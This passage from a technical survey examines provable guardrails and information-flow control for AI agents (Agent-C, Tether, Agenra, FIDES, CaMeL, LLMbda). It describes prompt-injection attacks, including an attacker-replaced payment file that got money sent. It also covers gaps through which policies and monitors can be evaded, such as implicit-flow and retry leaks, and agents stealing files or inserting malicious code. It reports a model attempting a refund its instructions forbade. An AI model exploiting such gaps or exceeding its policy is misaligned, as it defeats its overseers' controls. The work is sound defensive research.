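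A rule that requires a later action, such as "After opening a working copy, delete it", remains satisfiable for as long as the run continues, because the assistant might still delete the copy. If the assistant tries to finish without doing so, the solver finds no valid ending, and Agent-C ends the run with an error, leaving the copy on the disk. Kamath and colleagues' main theorem covers only runs that end without this error, which fits Schneider's finding that a monitor can't force a program to act.

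### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks), with a second language model playing the customer. They added 17 tasks for each business in which the customer asks for something forbidden, such as a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted that refund although its instructions prohibited it.

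They compared Agent-C with agents that had no guardrail and, for the open-weight models, with two others: AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against an English policy. "Conformance" is the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the policy. "Utility" is the share in which it kept to the policy and also completed the task. On ordinary shop tasks the results were:

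| Agent | Guardrail | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.69% | 25.52% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.10% | 9.57% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.06% | 37.39% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.04% | 76.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.46% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.88% | 71.01% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.62% |

On the shop's adversarial tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guardrail conformed in 23.53% of cases and completed the harmful goal in 29.41%. With Agent-C, it conformed in every case and never completed the harmful goal. On the airline tasks, however, Qwen3-32B had slightly higher utility with AgentSpec (38.67%) than with Agent-C (35.83%).

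The 100% conformance figure depends on what counts as the policy. Kamath and colleagues translated the benchmark's English policies into Agent-C's language by hand and measured conformance by analyzing each finished trace. To the extent that this analysis used the same formulas that Agent-C enforces, the theorem implies 100%, and the figure confirms that the software works. Such a check could not detect a formula that fails to capture the purpose of the English rule.

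The confirmation rule requires the agent to get the customer's approval before it changes an order. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed` to record the approval in the trace, and the formula requires a call to this tool before the change. But the agent makes the call itself, so it could call the tool and change the order without asking the customer, and the trace would still satisfy the formula.

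### What the induction leaves out

The proof behind Agent-C is an induction over the steps of a run:

- The empty trace satisfies the rules, in the sense that some continuation obeys them.
- Agent-C adds a call only if the solver finds that the longer trace still has such a continuation.
- Recording the call's output can't spoil this, because a rule may refer only to the outputs of earlier calls.
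- Agent-C lets a run end normally only if the solver confirms that the trace satisfies the rules as it stands.

Every run that ends normally therefore satisfies the formulas. The argument does not use the English policy, so each step would still be valid if the formulas were a bad translation of it.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into rules, then ran Qwen3-8B under them. Conformance was 100% and utility was 42.11%, the same as with the hand-written rules. They print both versions of the rule for `get_user_details`, a tool that returns a customer's personal details, and consider both correct.

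The hand-written rule requires the customer ID in the request to match the ID that an earlier identity check returned. The generated rule, as printed, has a wildcard in place of the requested ID, so it requires only that some identity check succeeded. It would therefore permit a customer who had identified herself to request a stranger's details.

The generated rule also contains a long clause that joins six conditions with "or" and restricts almost nothing. Each condition requires the agent to fetch the customer's details before using a particular tool, such as the one that cancels orders, and is automatically met if the agent never uses that tool. The clause can therefore fail only in a session that uses all six tools.

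Neither flaw lowered the score. A benchmark can detect the missing comparison only if some task leads the agent to request another customer's details and the scorer applies the stricter rule.

Agent-C also assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data while it works, so it could miss a revocation that arrives just before the email is sent.

### Tether

Agent-C works with tools whose arguments show what each call does. But a coding agent often has a single tool that runs any shell command, and a command's effects aren't always clear from its text. Under Moon and Varshney's method, a policy that permits arbitrary commands guarantees almost nothing.

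In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) run such commands before deciding whether to allow them. Tether executes each command on a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or contact another computer. A proxy holds any outgoing network traffic. Tether infers a list of simple actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", from these records and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits them, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

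Tether's memory consists of labels. Every file has one, on a scale from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and so does the agent itself, to record the most secret data that has entered its input. A second scale records whether data is trusted. Tether also tracks whether the agent has administrator rights. The main updates are:

| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a file | The agent's label rises to the file's label if that is higher |
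| The agent writes to a file | The file's label rises to the agent's label if that is higher |
| A command copies one file to another | The second file gets the first file's label, or its folder's if that is higher |
| A command uploads a file | None, but the policy first checks the labels |

This is the four-state machine with more levels and any number of files. If the record is Secret, copying it into `letter.txt` makes the letter Secret, and a rule that permits only Public uploads would then block uploading it. System calls don't show exactly which data went where, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the first as copied into the second. This causes false alarms but avoids missing a real copy.

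A log of events is a poor substitute for the labels. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds conditions about past events. A Dogwood rule can block an upload if an earlier event copied the secret file to the uploaded one. If the agent first copies the secret to a temporary file, a second rule has to link the two copies, and a third copy needs a third rule. With m kinds of copying actions, covering every chain of up to k copies takes

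```
m + m² + … + m^k
```

patterns. For three kinds of copying and five copies that is 363 patterns, and a chain of six copies evades them all. A single rule could block every file written after the agent touched the secret, but it would also stop harmless reports. With labels, one rule covers chains of any length, because each copy passes its label on.

### Proving that a policy keeps its promise

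Sistla and colleagues' test policy has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, so nobody can easily see by reading it that the rules leave no gap. Tether lets the author state an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the agent can reach. The author describes the bad states, and the theorem to prove in Lean is:

```
Safe  =  for every finite trace a₁, …, aₙ of actions,
         the state that the trace reaches under the policy is not bad
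```

One invariant is that Secret data never enters the agent's input. A state is bad if the agent's label is Secret. The policy permits the agent to read a file only if the file's label is at most Sensitive, and it treats data received from the network in the same way. The induction is then short:

- At the start, the agent's label is at most Sensitive.
- If the agent reads a file or receives data, its new label is the higher of two labels, and both are at most Sensitive.
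- All other actions leave the agent's label unchanged.
- An action that the policy refuses changes nothing.

The agent's label therefore never becomes Secret, however many actions the run has. The full theorem also has to show that the labels are accurate. It defines data flow without referring to labels, and establishes that nothing labeled Secret at the start flows into the agent's input.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for their policy. One is that the agent cannot gain administrator rights once it has seen sensitive or untrusted data. A hospital reviewing the policy could concentrate on the seven invariants and rely on Lean to check that the 24 rules satisfy them.

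A language model wrote the proofs, but Lean rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. If the invariant is false, some finite trace leads to a bad state. The model can propose such a trace, and anyone can check it by running it through the policy. The model's skill affects only whether it finds a proof or a counterexample. If it finds neither within its budget, the question remains open.

Secret data can reach an agent's input even when an invariant holds. Under the published rules, an agent may upload a Secret file to a service on its own machine, since the data stays local, and the upload changes no labels. If the service stores the file and the agent fetches it again, the data arrives with the service's label, which may be Public. The secret is then in the agent's input, although each step obeyed the policy. The theorem can be true only because its definition of a flow does not follow data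 through a service and back. Sistla and colleagues do place untraced services, such as databases, outside the system's scope, and they describe a stricter policy that blocks databases and background processes.

### Testing what Tether infers

The invariants concern Tether's list of inferred actions. No proof covers the step from system calls to that list, so Sistla and colleagues tested it. They generated chains of file operations with known correct labels, carried out each chain by randomly chosen means, such as pipes or direct copying inside the operating system, and compared the resulting labels with the correct ones. They also told an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash to steal a protected file or alter a forbidden one. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether. One gap in an early version was hard links, which give a file a second name.

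They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. For comparison they used Auto Mode, the monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, in which a language model reviews each command:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% (344 of 344) | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

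The 344 attacks are those in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena contain harm that no formal monitor can detect, because detecting it requires understanding the content. For example, an agent that inserts a malicious line into a program it is supposed to edit breaks no rule about files or networks.

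The 4.7% may also be too low for unfamiliar work, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by running drafts of it on benchmark traces until it stopped blocking too much. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 17 involved commands such as a search through every file on the machine. The search opened secret files, so Tether had to treat the agent as having read them.

### Permissions that run out

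Some rules limit how many times an agent may do something. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The system records how much of each quota the agent has used, what certain trusted lookups returned (here, Alice's address), which operation produced each value, and which exact calls a reviewer has approved. A failed attempt also counts against the quota, because the email might have been sent before the error occurred.

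A policy can fail even when the monitor works correctly. In this example, one rule required the text of the email to come from a tool called "Sanitize", which removes the private fields. But an attacker's document could also pass through Sanitize, satisfy the rule, and use up the only permission to release a record. Shivakumar and colleagues fixed this by adding a rule that requires the input to Sanitize to come from the report.

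The three systems remember different things, and their proofs establish different claims:

| System | What it remembers | What has a proof | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Each tool call with its arguments, output and related data | Every run that ends normally satisfies the formulas | The formulas express the policy, and the state checks return the truth |
| Tether | Labels on files and on the agent, and the agent's privileges | The policy keeps its invariants on traces of any length | Tether infers the right actions from system calls |
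| Agenra | Quotas used, lookup results, origins of values and approvals | A certified change of policy preserves every permitted workflow | The tools do what their declarations state, and the Python code around the core is correct |

Agenra's theorem concerns changes because organizations revise permissions all the time, and quotas make even generous revisions risky. Suppose the hospital assistant has two permissions, and the monitor charges each email to the first one that fits:

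1. One email to the pharmacy
2. One email to the insurer

Suppose the assistant can email the insurer and then the pharmacy, and the hospital widens the first permission to "one email to the pharmacy or the insurer". The email to the insurer now uses up the first permission, so no remaining permission covers the email to the pharmacy. Widening the permission has blocked a legitimate task, and it also lets the assistant email the insurer twice, which was forbidden before.

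To certify that a revision breaks nothing, Shivakumar and colleagues look for a relation R between the old and new records of quota used:

```
Start:   R(old₀, new₀)

Step:    if R(o, n) holds and the old policy accepts a call, giving o′,
         then the new policy accepts the same call, giving n′,
         with R(o′, n′)
```

If a suitable relation exists between the two policies, then by induction the new policy accepts every sequence of calls that the old one accepts. No such relation exists for the widened permission, because after the email to the insurer, the old policy still accepts an email to the pharmacy and the new policy doesn't.

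The conditions resemble those for refining a harness, but in the opposite direction. Each step under the old policy has a matching step under the new one, so the new policy permits everything the old one did and may permit more.

Larger quotas, permissions added at the end of the list, and reorderings of unrelated permissions always pass. For other revisions with finite quotas, Lean checks a proposed relation. In a test on 51 revisions that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, their checks certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The guarantee assumes that the agent makes one call at a time and that outside services return the same results under both policies.

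A revision can have a certificate and still be unsafe. When Shivakumar and colleagues raised the limit on sending Alice's report, every old workflow still worked, but the agent could also send the report a second time with a reviewer's approval. They search for such forbidden runs separately, in a finite model of what the tools and reviewers might do. The results hold only if the model includes everything that can happen.

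## Proofs about which data can influence an action

A patient who refuses consent wants the insurer to learn nothing about her diagnosis from the assistant. A list of events cannot show whether the assistant complied, because that depends on what it would have done if her diagnosis had been different.

### Comparing two runs

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave such requirements a precise form in 1982, under the name noninterference. Take two runs of a program that start with the same public data but different secrets. The program satisfies noninterference if, for every such pair, an observer who sees only the public outputs cannot tell the runs apart. For a program P without random choices, and with x ~ y meaning "x and y look the same to the observer", the condition is:

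```
x ~ y   →   P(x) ~ P(y)
```

Return to the assistant that may answer the insurer only with "Received" or "Under review", and consider two versions of it:

| Patient's diagnosis | Version A replies | Version B replies |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | "Under review" | "Under review" |
| Asthma | "Under review" | "Received" |

Version A satisfies noninterference and version B reveals which patients have diabetes, but both produce the same trace for a patient with diabetes. A monitor that observes only this run cannot distinguish the two versions, so it either blocks a harmless reply from version A or permits a leak from version B.

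The definition also covers attacks. Suppose the two runs differ only in the text of an insurer's email, and the observer sees only the parts of the output that the hospital wants to protect, such as the recipient of a payment. If those parts are always the same in both runs, nothing written in the email can change them.

### Labels and the program counter

A monitor cannot enforce noninterference exactly, so practical systems enforce a stricter rule that implies it. They label every piece of data and pass the labels along as the program computes, much as Tether does for files.

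*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that record both secrecy and trust. In the simplest scheme, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. A letter that combines the hospital's secret record with the insurer's untrusted email is therefore both secret and untrusted.

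Labels can also name people. Suppose Dr. Lee, Dr. Patel and the records office may read one document, and Dr. Lee, the records office and the laboratory may read another. Only Dr. Lee and the records office may read a summary of both, so the join for secrecy is the intersection of the two sets of readers. For trust, the join is the union of the two sets of possible writers, since anyone who could change either document could influence the summary.

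Copying isn't the only way for information to spread. Consider version B as a program:

```
if diagnosis == "diabetes":  reply = "Under review"
else:                        reply = "Received"
```

Hospital staff wrote both replies in advance, and neither contains anything secret, so a system that tracks only copied data would label the reply public. But the choice between them reveals the secret, and researchers call this kind of leak an implicit flow.

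To catch implicit flows, the system also labels the current position in the program, using what is called the program-counter label. When the program branches on the diagnosis, this label becomes secret. Everything the program computes inside the branch gets at least that label, so `reply` becomes secret, and a rule that permits only public data in emails to insurers blocks it. The same rule would block a program that sends "Received" in both branches, although that program reveals nothing about the diagnosis.

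### A planner and a reader

Labels are hard to use with a language model because any part of its input may affect any part of its output. The safe choice is to label each reply with the join of all labels in the input. But then, once the assistant has read a single email from outside, all its later tool calls are untrusted.

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and makes the tool calls without ever reading untrusted data. A quarantined model, which cannot call tools, reads that data and returns a value. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that keeping untrusted data out of the planner's input lets the system act more freely under the same label rules. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, build on this design.

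FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, gives the planner placeholders. Whenever a tool returns data whose label is stricter than the label of the conversation, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Suppose a clinician asks the assistant to summarize the three latest emails for Dr. Lee:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the untrusted text as `#emails`.
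2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarize `#emails`. FIDES stores the answer as `#summary`.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with Dr. Lee as recipient and `#summary` as text.

A hidden instruction in one of the emails can spoil the summary or leave it empty, but it cannot change the recipient or cause another tool call, because the planner set the recipient and the tool calls before any untrusted text could reach it. A policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body.

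Other tasks depend on what the emails contain. For example, the planner may need to create a calendar entry only if someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES lets the planner query the quarantined model for a true-or-false answer, and the software that generates the reply permits no other output. A policy can then accept the answer on the grounds that one bit is too small to carry an instruction.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that if the exact tool calls from one run are repeated on a data store with different secrets, the public part of the store ends up the same. It doesn't require that the agent would have made the same calls with the other secrets, so an agent that calls one public tool for patients with diabetes and another for everyone else can satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover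 timing or the size of network messages, and the proof treats the language model as a fixed function without random choices.

Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property deliberately. They argue that full noninterference would essentially forbid any tool call with public effects after a call that might read a secret. The hospital's insurer might accept that restriction, but an assistant that could do nothing public after opening a record would have few uses.

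CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, has the planner write a whole program from the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, tracks labels and checks a policy before each tool call. The planner has more freedom than in a fixed loop because the program can contain any branches the task needs. But CaMeL has no soundness theorem comparable to the one for FIDES, and the paper describes formalization as important further work.

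### The branch not taken

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL's tracking can miss a leak. Their example concerns a bank balance, but the same program works for the hospital:

```
1  diabetic = true
2  flag     = true
3  if diagnosis == "diabetes":  flag = false
4  if flag:                     diabetic = false
5  if diabetic:                 email_insurer("Under review")
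```

CaMeL does use a program-counter label, and it would block an email sent directly from inside line 3. When a branch changes a variable instead, CaMeL raises that variable's label, but only if the branch runs:

| Line | Patient with diabetes | Any other patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The branch runs. `flag` becomes false and secret. | The branch does not run. `flag` stays true and public. |
| 4 | The branch does not run. `diabetic` stays true and public. | The branch runs. `diabetic` becomes false and stays public. |
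| 5 | The email leaves. | No email leaves. |

In both columns, `diabetic` ends up labeled public, even though its value is the secret. For the patient with diabetes, the secret leaks because the interpreter skips the assignment on line 4, and it labels only the assignments it runs. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

A known remedy is to stop the program whenever it tries to change a public variable inside a secret branch. The program above would then stop at line 3 if the patient has diabetes and otherwise finish without sending an email, so the insurer would receive nothing in either case. Anyone who could see whether the program had stopped would still learn one bit, but most guarantees of this kind allow this leak.

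Leaking one bit per run is tolerable only if there are few runs. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, and this loop has no labels. The loop detects whether the policy blocked an attempt, which may depend on a secret, but starts the next attempt as if no secret had influenced it. Each attempt can test another part of the secret, so enough attempts can reveal all of it.

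An attacker would first have to get CaMeL's planner to write such a program, and the planner doesn't read untrusted data directly. It does receive error messages from failed attempts. CaMeL censors these to limit the information they carry, but without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into fixed text made the result trusted, a flaw that ordinary code could trigger by accident.

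### LLMbda

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such gaps by proof. It is based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and every rule for running a program specifies how labels pass from inputs to results.

The conversation with the language model is part of the program's state, and it has a label too. Four operations act on it:

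- *Send* adds a message. The conversation's label becomes the join of its old label and the message's label.
- *Receive* gets the model's reply, reads it as a piece of code, and runs that code with the conversation's label as the program-counter label.
- *Fork* makes a temporary copy of the conversation for one computation, then restores the original.
- *Clear* empties the conversation.

The program can send inside a secret branch only if the conversation is already secret. Otherwise it stops, for the same reason as at line 3 above.

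With these operations, the two-model design takes a single line of a program, here in simplified notation:

```
quarantine(question)  =  fork( clear; send question; receive )
```

If the assistant uses it to ask what an insurer's letter is about, the trust label changes like this:

| Step | Trust label of the current conversation |
|---|---|
| The clinician's request is in the conversation | Trusted |
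| Fork, then clear | Trusted (an empty copy) |
| Send the question with the letter | Untrusted |
| Receive the answer | Untrusted, and so is the answer |
| The fork ends | Trusted (the original conversation) |

The answer keeps its untrusted label when it returns to the main program. If the program added it to the main conversation, that conversation would become untrusted too. A programmer can therefore arrange conversations differently, and the labels will still track what has influenced what. CaMeL and FIDES build the division between the two models into their architecture.

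In LLMbda, tools enforce the policy with an operation that checks a value's label and stops the program if the label is too strict. An email tool could use this check to require a trusted subject line or to refuse a secret body.

### Random replies and failed runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when they start with the same secret. The theorem about LLMbda therefore compares the probabilities of visible outcomes under two secrets. For a fixed choice of what the observer may see, let μ(q) be the probability that a run with the first secret finishes with the visible outcome q, and let ν(q) be the same probability for the second secret. Summed over all outcomes, μ and ν may each total less than 1, because some runs stop at a label check or never finish.

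If every run finished, the natural requirement would be μ = ν. When runs can fail, exact equality is too strict, since a label check may stop more runs for one secret than for the other. Garby and colleagues first compared only the runs that finish, but this is the wrong definition. Suppose the model picks "Received" or "Under review" with equal probability, and a check stops the run when the patient has diabetes and the model picked "Received". Among finished runs, a patient with diabetes always gets "Under review", while other patients get it half the time. The two distributions differ, although the secret has affected only which runs fail.

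The theorem instead requires μ and ν to be compatible. This means that some list of probabilities ω is at least as large as both for every outcome and still adds up to no more than 1:

```
μ(q) ≤ ω(q)   and   ν(q) ≤ ω(q)   for every q,      Σ ω(q) ≤ 1
```

Here is a compatible pair, with failure rates of 2% and 4%:

| Outcome | Diabetes (μ) | Asthma (ν) | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Received" | 60% | 56% | 60% |
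| "Under review" | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| Total of finished runs | 98% | 96% | 100% |

If the failed runs had finished in the right way, both patients would have had the same 60–40 split. If the second patient's figures had been 50% and 46%, ω would have needed a total of at least 106%, so the pair would not have been compatible.

Garby and colleagues also prove a bound on how far apart the two lists can be. Define their distance as half the sum of the differences between them. Then:

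```
½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|   ≤   ½ (failure rate of μ + failure rate of ν)
```

With failure rates of 2% and 4%, the distance is at most 3%. For each outcome, the difference between the two probabilities is twice the larger one minus their sum. The larger probabilities add up to at most 1, so the differences add up to at most 2 − 0.98 − 0.96 = 0.06, and the distance is half this total. The example reaches the limit, since half of 4% + 2% is 3%.

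The bound is useful only when failures are rare. A program that always fails for patients with diabetes and never for anyone else satisfies the theorem, and the bound then allows a distance of 50%. An insurer who could see whether a reply arrived would learn the diagnosis. Inside LLMbda, a program cannot catch a failed label check and continue, which prevents the retry leak found in CaMeL. But the theorem covers one run at a time. Separate hospital software that restarted failed runs and changed them based on earlier failures could cause the same leak.

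### A proof that skips the secrets

Proving the theorem requires a suitable ω for every pair of runs. Garby and colleagues construct ω from a second set of rules for running programs. Under these rules, whenever a computation acquires a label that the observer may not see, the program skips the computation and continues with an empty placeholder. The first version of the reply program, for instance, would skip the whole branch on the diagnosis and leave a secret placeholder instead of the reply.

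The proof needs three facts about this skipping version:

1. It gives each visible outcome at least as high a probability as the real program does, because a computation that the program skips cannot fail.
2. It gives the same probabilities for both secrets, since it never uses them.
3. Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the skipping version's probabilities for the two secrets. Then:

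```
μ  ≤  ω₁  =  ω₂  ≥  ν
```

The common value is the ω that compatibility requires.

Earlier work by Geoffrey Smith and Rafael Alpízar obtained a similar result by deleting the secret parts from a program's text. That isn't possible here because an agent's model writes some of the code while the program runs, so the secret parts have to be skipped during execution. The full set of rules for skipping has 76 entries. The proof, checked in Lean, covers every program in the language, including those that run model-written code, and makes no assumption about how the software turns a reply into code.

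The theorem also applies directly to the program that runs. LLMbda's interpreter, which is the harness that calls the model in live use, is a Lean function. Garby and colleagues proved that its results have the probabilities the theorem describes, provided that the model's replies are independent draws from fixed distributions. To their knowledge, no earlier agent harness had machine-checked security theorems about the program that executes. The proof does not cover the code that contacts the model over the network, which it treats as an unknown source of replies.

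### Endorsement

Some tasks require the assistant to act on untrusted data. Suppose the hospital wants it to sort insurers' letters and put a category such as "claim" or "complaint" in the subject line of each acknowledgment. The category is untrusted because the quarantined model gets it from the letter. An email tool that requires a trusted subject would therefore reject the category.

Endorsement deliberately relabels such a value as trusted. If the program first ensures that the category is one of eight fixed tags, the insurer can influence only which tag appears, so each endorsement lets through at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With three bits, the insurer could cause a letter to be filed in the wrong place but could not insert a sentence of its choice.

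The program has to endorse a copy of the untrusted value first, then check the copy against the list and release it only if it is on the list. If the program checked the value before endorsing it, the check would make the program counter untrusted, and an endorsement inside a branch that depends on the check would have no effect. Garby and colleagues show how to write such a program but leave a formal proof of the three-bit limit to future work.

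Endorsement cannot make a secret public. It takes only the trust part of the new label from the programmer and copies the secrecy part from the value:

```
new label  =  program counter  ⊔  ( trust chosen by the program,  secrecy of the value )
```

If the assistant endorses a diagnosis, the diagnosis becomes trusted but stays secret, so an email tool that rejects secret data still rejects it. Garby and colleagues prove a second version of their theorem for an observer who ignores trust labels. It guarantees that secrets stay secret, in the sense above, whatever untrusted text the attacker supplies and however the program endorses it. The protection of trusted data is weaker because each endorsement is an exception to it.

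The program-counter label also limits which code can endorse values. Code that the model writes after reading an insurer's letter runs with an untrusted program counter, so any endorsement in it leaves the value untrusted. The remaining risk is that a program endorses part of a letter and then generates code from it. That code runs as trusted, so its own endorsements take effect. A programmer can prevent this chain of endorsements by giving endorsed values a permanent mark and refusing to endorse them again.

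### Two successful attacks in 1,296 runs

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. For each task, the agent's planner writes a program and first runs it in a practice environment with made-up data. The planner may fail and try again there, because nothing in that environment is secret or untrusted. It then writes a final program for the real data.

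The banking suite has 16 tasks and 9 attacks. Running each of the 144 combinations three times with three language models gives 1,296 attacked runs, and two of the attacks succeeded. For comparison, Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with two of the models. The table shows how many tasks each system completed without attacks, out of 48 (16 tasks, three times each):

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
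|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not reported | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL without its policies | 32 | Not tested | 34 |
| CaMeL with its policies | 18 | Not tested | 18 |

Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori provides security with almost no loss of usefulness, while CaMeL's policies cut its completed tasks roughly in half. The comparison favors Randori in that its tools enforce only part of CaMeL's policies, in a somewhat looser form, so the difference between 36 and 18 completed tasks reflects the rules as well as the systems. The figures are also imprecise because there were only 16 distinct tasks. The 95% intervals are 75% ± 19 percentage points for Randori and 37.5% ± 27 percentage points for CaMeL.

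The two-in-1,296 figure reflects the division between planner and reader more than the theorem, because the benchmark leaves label checks few attacks to stop. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack requires a tool that the program for the task would never call. If the user asks for a summary of recent payments, the planner writes a program that contains no transfer, and text that arrives later cannot add one. The planner's isolation stops these attacks without any labels. Only the other 47 combinations, or 423 runs, test Randori's labels. Even in those, CaMeL without policies resisted all 141 attacks with GPT-5.2 and 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5.

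Both successful attacks on Randori occurred with GPT-5.2, in runs of the same combination of user task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Because the task required payment details from the file, the planner wrote a program that endorsed them. At run time, the program read the attacker's details, endorsed them, and sent the money.

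The theorem holds in these runs. It allows endorsed data to influence trusted actions, and after endorsement it protects only secrets, none of which leaked. Without endorsement, the label check would have blocked this payment, but also the one the user wanted. A limit of eight tags wouldn't help either, because an account number has too many possible values. The user told the agent to trust the file, and the labels can't show whether a request in it is honest because they record only where data came from. The same kind of attack succeeded in the original evaluation of CaMeL, whose developers consider it outside the threats they address.

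LLMbda does not prevent a planner from endorsing more than it needs. If a program contains no endorsements, the protection is complete within the formal model, even if an attacker controls the planner. Adding endorsements makes the protection depend partly on the planner's judgment. The planner writes them before it sees any untrusted data, so a reviewer could read the program and refuse an endorsement before anything runs.

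### When labels spread

A common objection to this approach is that labels only become stricter, until everything is labeled secret and untrusted and the system permits nothing.

The objection is correct for a simple agent. Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on all four parts of AgentDojo, both as a basic agent that reads everything into one conversation and as FIDES. These are the percentages of tasks completed without attacks:

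| AgentDojo part | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service, policies cut the basic agent's completion rate from 93.3% to 20%. Hiding untrusted data in variables recovered part of the loss on Slack, office work and banking tasks. In the travel tasks, the policies let most tools run on untrusted data as long as no secret left the system, so the basic agent lost nothing. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks and averaged 16 percentage points more than the basic agent across all four sets of tasks. Both models are now old, and later ones may handle variables better.

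With policies enabled, no system in this experiment let through an attack that violated them. But Costa and colleagues knew where the attacks were, and they labeled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A hospital would have to decide which fields to trust without knowing where attacks will appear.

Several methods can limit the spread of labels. Labeling each field separately lets the agent use an email's trusted date even when its text is untrusted. Quarantine keeps untrusted text out of the main conversation, and short fixed answers can pass a little of its information back in. Some researchers also try to lower a reply's label by estimating which parts of the input influenced it, though that requires a reliable way to measure influence inside the network.

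None of these helps when the task itself calls for a forbidden flow. Garby and colleagues describe a similar system written in Haskell, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. Its developers observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Counting those refusals as failures makes the approach look worse than it is. The hospital's assistant works correctly when it refuses to pay an invoice because an email is the only evidence for the account number. Someone with the authority to do so can then confirm the payment, which counts as an endorsement.

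### Labels in practice

Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes FIDES as an experimental feature. The toolkit gives each piece of content a trust label and a secrecy label, passes the labels through tool calls, and checks the policy before a sensitive tool runs. According to Microsoft, most agents in production still defend against prompt injection with a cautionary instruction to the model or a handwritten list of permitted actions.

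Microsoft's *Information-flow control* calls the technique a deterministic security system, meaning that the same labels and the same request always produce the same decision. The labels can still be wrong. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although somebody may have shared it more widely. If the hospital's assistant used the same method and a clinician forwarded a diagnosis to the wrong address, the assistant would count the accidental recipient among the permitted readers.

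*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) takes a different approach, called CXI, which lets the model read untrusted text and checks each action immediately before it runs. Each field of a tool call needs its own authority. For example, a build log (the record of a program being compiled and tested) may supply the path of the file to repair, but not the choice of tool or the statement that a manager has approved the change. Trusted code can release a value from untrusted text, but each release applies to only one field.

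A field's content alone does not establish its authority. If a tool's name is chosen only because an email asked for it, CXI counts the choice as untrusted, even if the name comes from the hospital's approved list. CXI also requires separate authority for the action to happen at all, which covers retries and repeated payments. If the payload is something another program will execute, such as a database command, CXI requires authorization for its exact effect. All these approvals must refer to the same action, so an agent cannot combine permission for one email with the recipient of another.

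Santos-Grueiro's tests of the design included 720 runs on AgentDojo and 400 runs in which an agent worked on software projects. In the software runs, the agent safely completed 231 tasks, and no unauthorized field, effect or action got through.

CXI does not claim noninterference inside the model. Its check depends on a record of what influenced each field, and that record has to include every influence that matters. The gate rejects an action whose record is missing or ambiguous, but accepts one whose record attributes a choice to the user when an email caused it.

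## Proofs about the neural network itself

A gate that relies on a record of what influenced the model is only as reliable as that record. The record would have a firmer basis if someone could prove how a network's output depends on its input. Such a proof might also cover the wording of an email, which proofs about the harness leave out.

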